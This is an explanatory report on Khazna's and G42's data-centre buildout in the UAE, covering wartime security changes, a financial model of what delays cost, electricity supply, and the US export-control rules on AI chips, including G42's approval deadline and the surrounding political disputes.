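On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus, citing six anonymous sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the 5 GW would now probably be spread across a network of data centres around the country. Stargate UAE would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the remaining capacity would go to several other locations.

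Officials have considered protective measures including blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, drone and missile interceptors, and drone-jamming equipment. They are also considering putting some halls underground. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be housed inside mountains, which are mainly in the UAE's north and north-east. Reuters couldn't establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how it would affect the budget and schedule.

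G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's specifics under "continuous review". This doesn't really contradict the report, whose sources also expected the first phase to go ahead. G42 could be on schedule with Stargate UAE while its owners reconsider the other 4 GW.

If the plan changes from one campus to several smaller sites, Khazna is fairly well placed to build them. It already runs about 30 sites and builds from a standard modular design, so ten medium-sized projects would be closer to its ordinary business than one enormous campus. Users would hardly notice the difference, because a few hundred extra kilometres of fibre add only a millisecond or two. Training large models would be harder, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and work best on one site. A dispersed network would therefore suit companies running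 finished models better than companies training new ones. Khazna would also lose some of the savings from sharing roads, substations and crews.

The simpler kinds of protection seem affordable. Perimeter walls and shielding for servers might add 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre, according to Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels and so has an interest in a low estimate. For Khazna's probable $6 billion to $9 billion share of Stargate UAE, that would add $300 million to $630 million. The estimate leaves out missile interceptors and tunnels, which could cost far more, and it is unclear whether Khazna or the state would pay for them.

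Observers disagree about how much the attacks matter. After the March strikes, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf’s grand AI plans* that the fundamentals hadn't changed and that the Gulf states would press ahead, as they have so far. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites satellite images that suggest work on Stargate UAE continued, but says the war has "almost certainly" slowed it. Customers were always more likely to hesitate than governments. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, such projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Khazna would owe its lenders even then, but it said that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand.

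### What the war costs a data centre

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to roughly estimate the damage. They estimated the value over twelve years of a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in each of ten countries, counting construction, chips, electricity, taxes, revenue and the site's final value. The data centre in the United States was worth roughly $10 billion.

Speed mattered more than any other factor on the supply side. A one-year delay cost the American site $543 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Before the war, the UAE was the quickest of the ten countries, taking about 22 months from project approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. This count starts once a developer has its main permits and a source of power, so it leaves out the early planning. The UAE came first mostly because of its speed, with a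 value 3.5% above the American one.

They then added two versions of the war:

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs other than IT | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Even a short war puts the UAE behind the United States, and a long one drops it to sixth place. Much of the loss comes from delay. A six-month delay reduces the American site's value by about 3.5%, and a similar effect in the UAE would explain about two-thirds of the loss in the short war.

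*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the British research institute GovAI, estimated that the total cost of building and operating a 100 MW data centre is about the same in the UAE and the US, not counting the time it takes to connect a large site to the grid. The UAE's economic advantage therefore seems to depend on builders like Khazna finishing early, which the war makes harder.

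It is hard to say which column describes 2026. The fighting had lasted more than six months by September, which suggests the long war, but the first 200 MW had been delayed by only about three months, and Khazna hasn't explained the delay. The insurance rates assumed in both columns may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to 5% of the amount covered. That is at least five times the rate in their scenarios, though prices may have fallen since. At 5%, insuring all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion a year.

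The model is also based on an investor who owns both the building and the chips, which in Abu Dhabi belong to different companies. By the American figures, a three-month delay costs $178 million per 100 MW, so the delay from the third quarter to the fourth might cost around $360 million for the whole 200 MW. Most of that would be the value of computing that OpenAI and Oracle could otherwise have used or sold. Khazna would lose some rent and pay any penalties in its contracts.

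Demand could still outweigh all of this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%, more than the UAE loses to the United States even in the long war. They trust the model's trends more than any single figure because much of the relevant data is private.

### Where the electricity would come from

At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of current UAE demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If that quarter is 5 GW, the country now uses about 20 GW. The first 200 MW would add only 1% to demand and Stargate UAE 5%, which a growing grid can probably absorb, but the later phases will be harder to supply.

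The estimate of a quarter may also be too low. If the 5 GW covers only the computers, cooling would add to it, and at Khazna's average efficiency the campus would draw 7 GW, more than a third of current demand. Newer buildings with liquid cooling should be more efficient than that average.

The original plan was to power the campus with a mix of nuclear, solar and gas. The UAE's one nuclear plant, Barakah, has four reactors and a capacity of about 5.6 GW. The full campus would need nearly that much power, and Barakah's electricity already has other users. Unless the UAE builds more reactors, those users will need other sources to replace any nuclear power that goes to the campus.

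Solar power is growing faster. In July 2026 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable-energy company, secured funding for a $6.1 billion project that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries (Nagraj, 2026, *Masdar secures funding for $6.1bn 'round-the-clock' clean energy project*). Averaged over day and night, the plant should produce about a quarter of its peak, or roughly 1.3 GW. The batteries could supply 1 GW for 19 hours. The plant's entire output would be about enough for Stargate UAE, with some left for cooling. Powering the full 5 GW campus would take at least four such plants.

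Gas will probably have to cover much of the difference, since gas plants can run at any hour. Developers can also put gas turbines beside a data centre to power it while they wait for a grid connection. These are expensive to run, but the price of power matters less to a tenant losing hundreds of millions of dollars to a delay.

If the later phases were spread across the country, no single part of the grid would have to carry 5 GW, and an attack on one substation would shut down less of the computing. But Khazna would need a separate high-voltage connection for each site, and would have to wait for transformers for each one.

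## How do US export rules decide which chips Khazna's buildings can hold?

Khazna can supply a tenant with power and cooling, but the US government decides whether the tenant may install advanced American AI chips. Since July 2026, a short list of recipients in the UAE, including G42, OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, has been allowed to receive these chips without a licence. Khazna isn't on the list, but it probably doesn't need to be because it is a landlord.

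### Why American law reaches a building in Abu Dhabi

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of the chips, and its rules still apply after the chips go abroad. An exporter may need BIS's permission to ship a chip from the United States, and anyone who later sends it to a third country or transfers it to another company inside the UAE may need permission too. The controls depend on how powerful a chip is, regardless of who makes it, so G42 couldn't avoid them by switching from Nvidia to AMD or Cerebras.

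BIS looks at who receives the goods abroad, called the ultimate consignee, and at the end users who put them to work. In a typical Khazna hall the tenant is both. Khazna never takes delivery of the servers, so it is probably neither. (BIS hasn't published a ruling on Khazna, and the answer would change if Khazna bought chips itself.)

This saves Khazna a lot of paperwork but makes it dependent on how the US government regards its tenants. Permission granted to Khazna wouldn't cover a tenant, because every end user has to qualify. If BIS turns a tenant down, the tenant can use its hall only for less powerful computers. The rules barely affect companies that run ordinary cloud servers in Khazna's older buildings.

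### From the Biden rules to the first delivery

The licence requirement comes from the Biden administration, which expanded its chip controls in 2023. But the administration also supported Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It created a voluntary programme through which BIS could approve data-centre operators in advance if they accepted strict compliance measures.

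In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and restricted chip sales to many of them, including the UAE. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the US and UAE presidents unveiled the campus. But chip shipments didn't begin, because an older rule still required approval for every sale to the UAE, as Just Security explains.

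The two governments were meanwhile negotiating a larger deal. Fortune (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. In exchange, the UAE committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to a BIS statement cited by The Jerusalem Post.

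The US was slow to license chip sales to the UAE. In October 2025 it approved sales to American operators there but reportedly left out G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. On 19 November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and gave Humain, a Saudi AI company, the same allowance (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). The approval came with security and reporting requirements. According to Just Security, American officials had reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges first.

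The first chips arrived on 8 May 2026, nearly six months later. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said of his country's reliance on American technology, "We are not hedging" (The National, 2026). The size of the shipment isn't public, and by July G42 had received no others.

### How many chips fill a building

Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100 MW data centre. That is 350 chips per megawatt, or about 2.9 kW per chip, including its share of the site's other power use. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) puts the capacity of the whole campus at 2.5 million processors, which is 500 per megawatt.

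| | At 350 chips per MW | At 500 chips per MW |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| All of Stargate UAE (1 GW) | 350,000 | 500,000 |
| Full campus (5 GW) | 1.75 million | 2.5 million |

Both ratios are rough. Some of the gap may come from counting, since Nvidia mounts two AI processors on each GB300 module and reports rarely make clear whether they mean modules or processors. The November licence also covers computing power "equivalent to" 35,000 GB300s, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. If G42 bought newer chips that do more computing per watt, the chips allowed under the same licence would fill a smaller building.

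Even so, the November approval was small compared with what Khazna is building. By the lower ratio, it covers enough chips to fill half of the first 200 MW, or a tenth of Stargate UAE, although G42 said in a press release carried by AAP that it enabled "full-scale deployment". Peng Xiao of G42 said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online, according to TNW. They could be enough to switch the site on, but filling it would take about twice as many chips as the approval covers.

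The quota reported in May 2025 was much larger, at 500,000 chips a year. At these ratios, those chips would fill between 1 and 1.4 GW every year, while Khazna planned to add a little over 1 GW by 2030. G42's one-fifth share alone would fill 200 to 290 MW a year. If the US had issued licences at that rate, the number of chips in Khazna's buildings would have been limited by how fast it could build.

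### What BIS changed in July 2026

BIS rewrote its rules for the UAE, effective 10 July 2026, in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register. The new rules are narrower than many headlines suggested.

The regulations sort countries into groups. BIS took the UAE out of two groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). It then put the UAE into A:5, the group with the widest access to licence exceptions, alongside India, South Korea and much of Europe.

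For AI chips, that move alone would have removed the licence requirement for most buyers. On paper, BIS requires a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. In practice it enforces this only for certain D groups, and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. But BIS wrote in a special exception to keep the requirement for the UAE. A buyer there still needs a licence unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a new list, Supplement No. 8:

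| Recipient | Advanced AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the STA exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a US licence exception that covers some military items, satellites and industrial equipment, as well as security equipment for data centres, such as thermal-imaging cameras. Microsoft could use it to import cameras for a hall it rents, but Khazna, which guards the perimeter, couldn't use it to import its own cameras.

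Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, disputes press reports that the rule made this hardware licence-free for the whole country, since BIS must still approve recipients by name. Approved companies also remain subject to separate bans on dangerous uses and users, such as weapons programmes and blacklisted companies. But BIS set no limit on how many chips approved companies may receive, and the security conditions attached to G42's earlier licence don't apply to new licence-free shipments.

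The list now includes all five American companies that Semafor named in September 2025 as being in talks to rent computing capacity at the campus: Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It also includes Stargate UAE's operators, OpenAI and Oracle. Two of Khazna's existing tenants, e& and Equinix, are not on the list, so they would need either to get a licence for advanced chips or to be added to it.

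### Khazna's own position

BIS doesn't name Khazna in Supplement No. 8, and G42's entry almost certainly doesn't cover it. The rule extends approval to subsidiaries only for the American companies. For G42, BIS named one subsidiary in the entry and listed Core42 separately, which would have been unnecessary if G42's approval automatically covered its whole group. Khazna also can't rely on the entry for government agencies, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations and government contractors from it.

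Khazna could apply to join the list, since Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, whereas ordinary licences can take months. But a place on the list would help Khazna only if it started to own computers or take delivery of them for tenants, which would be a departure from its wholesale business.

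BIS made a smaller concession to MGX, one of Khazna's shareholders. It wrote that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. MGX still has to apply, and the statement doesn't cover companies in which it has invested.

Supplement No. 8 covers only the UAE, so the rule doesn't help Khazna's plans in Saudi Arabia, and a tenant in Dammam would need separate permission. BIS doesn't enforce the requirement against most buyers in Italy, which was already in A:5.

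### G42's plan to become a US company

BIS gave G42 and Core42 270 days, until 6 April 2027, to become "U.S. companies", a term the rule doesn't define. If they haven't done so by then, they must apply again to stay on the list. Under a note to the list, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would be wise to get written confirmation even if it becomes a U.S. company in time.

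Emirati officials had told the Americans they planned for G42 to become a US company owned mainly by US investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post in July. In September G42 was still in exploratory talks. It was considering setting up a new company in the United States as well as selling a majority stake, according to TNW. AGBI, a Gulf business news service, also reported that month that the plans were at an early stage. No deal appears to have followed by early December, four months before the deadline.

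A sale therefore looks unlikely to close by April. The buyer would take control of a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and both governments would want to examine the terms. BIS could extend the deadline, or G42 could set up an American holding company and argue that this is enough. TNW's claim that American ownership is the only arrangement that wouldn't need renewing seems too strong, because BIS can amend its own list at any time, including the American part.

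The effect on Khazna depends on who takes delivery of the chips. If OpenAI or Oracle receives the chips for Stargate UAE, the deadline hardly matters, because the American companies' approvals have no end date. If G42 buys them for OpenAI to use, as Peng's January remark suggests, deliveries after 6 April could require licences again. Chips for the first 200 MW would probably still be arriving then, since it is unlikely to reach full capacity before late 2027. Chips already delivered would presumably stay, because the list governs who may receive them.

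If BIS moved G42 to the American part of the list, the approval would extend to its subsidiaries, including Khazna, which could then receive advanced chips in its own name without a licence.

### The argument over China

Critics of the rule worry most that Chinese companies will use the chips. Smuggling chips out of a Khazna building would be difficult, since a full liquid-cooled rack weighs more than a tonne and guards watch the site. Renting computing time over the internet is much easier to hide, because the chips stay in the building. BIS still requires a licence to supply chips to companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies are, but this doesn't necessarily stop them from renting time on someone else's chips.

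Until July, the US limited remote access from China through the conditions in its export licences. Just Security points out that those limits no longer apply when the chips don't need a licence. It also warns that the US now has less visibility and legal authority to help protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft. Khazna can't make up for this, because it deliberately avoids knowing what its tenants run.

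G42's past ties to China add to the suspicion. Il Foglio writes that Chinese technology filled the group's data centres until two years ago, and some of that equipment presumably stood in Khazna's halls. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor. "We cannot work with both sides," Peng said (Confino, 2023). He later told Bloomberg that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. By then a leading US lawmaker had urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, citing allegations in The New York Times that the company denied.

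G42 also removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. Microsoft received the right to audit how G42 uses its technology, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on G42's word. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

G42 addresses security concerns mainly through its Regulated Technology Environment, the compliance system it built for handling American chips. In April 2026 the State Department described the system as "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The two sides were also discussing a "common operating picture", a monitoring system meant to let American officials check that nobody was using G42's computers in breach of US rules. Helberg had told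 Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build it, but in April the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it, so it probably wasn't running yet.

These measures seem useful, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. Helberg described the monitoring as covering clusters that G42 owns, which could leave out other tenants' computers in Khazna's buildings. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran doesn't show that it can keep a data centre secure. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, disagrees, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and arguing that the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

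### The Trump family's crypto business

Other critics question why the administration agreed. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE, including access to advanced chips, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

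MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs, used a World Liberty digital currency for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a republished CNBC report. When BIS then promised MGX favourable reviews, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify.

The White House denies any conflict of interest. Helberg told Congress that the US wants to export the chips, and that the suspicion rests on a false assumption that the UAE couldn't have obtained them otherwise. The payments and the policy decisions are both on record, but nobody has shown that one caused the other, and no official inquiry has found wrongdoing. The dispute is still a commercial risk for Khazna because a later administration could use it as grounds for taking G42 off the list.

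### The case for selling the chips

BIS gave mainly military and diplomatic reasons for the change. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and the country's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In the rule itself, BIS adds that the UAE has its own trade controls and that BIS keeps an export control officer there. Just Security objects that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

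Soliman argues more broadly that if the US sets clear security standards and sells chips to countries that meet them, emerging markets have a reason to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. Refusing to sell to G42 might have sent it back to Huawei, although Huawei would have struggled to supply chips as good as Nvidia's in such numbers.

But Soliman was writing in January 2026, when G42's chips still came with security and reporting conditions. His argument therefore supports that kind of conditional licence better than it supports the July rule. The April 2027 deadline gives BIS a chance to restore those conditions for G42, but not for the American companies.
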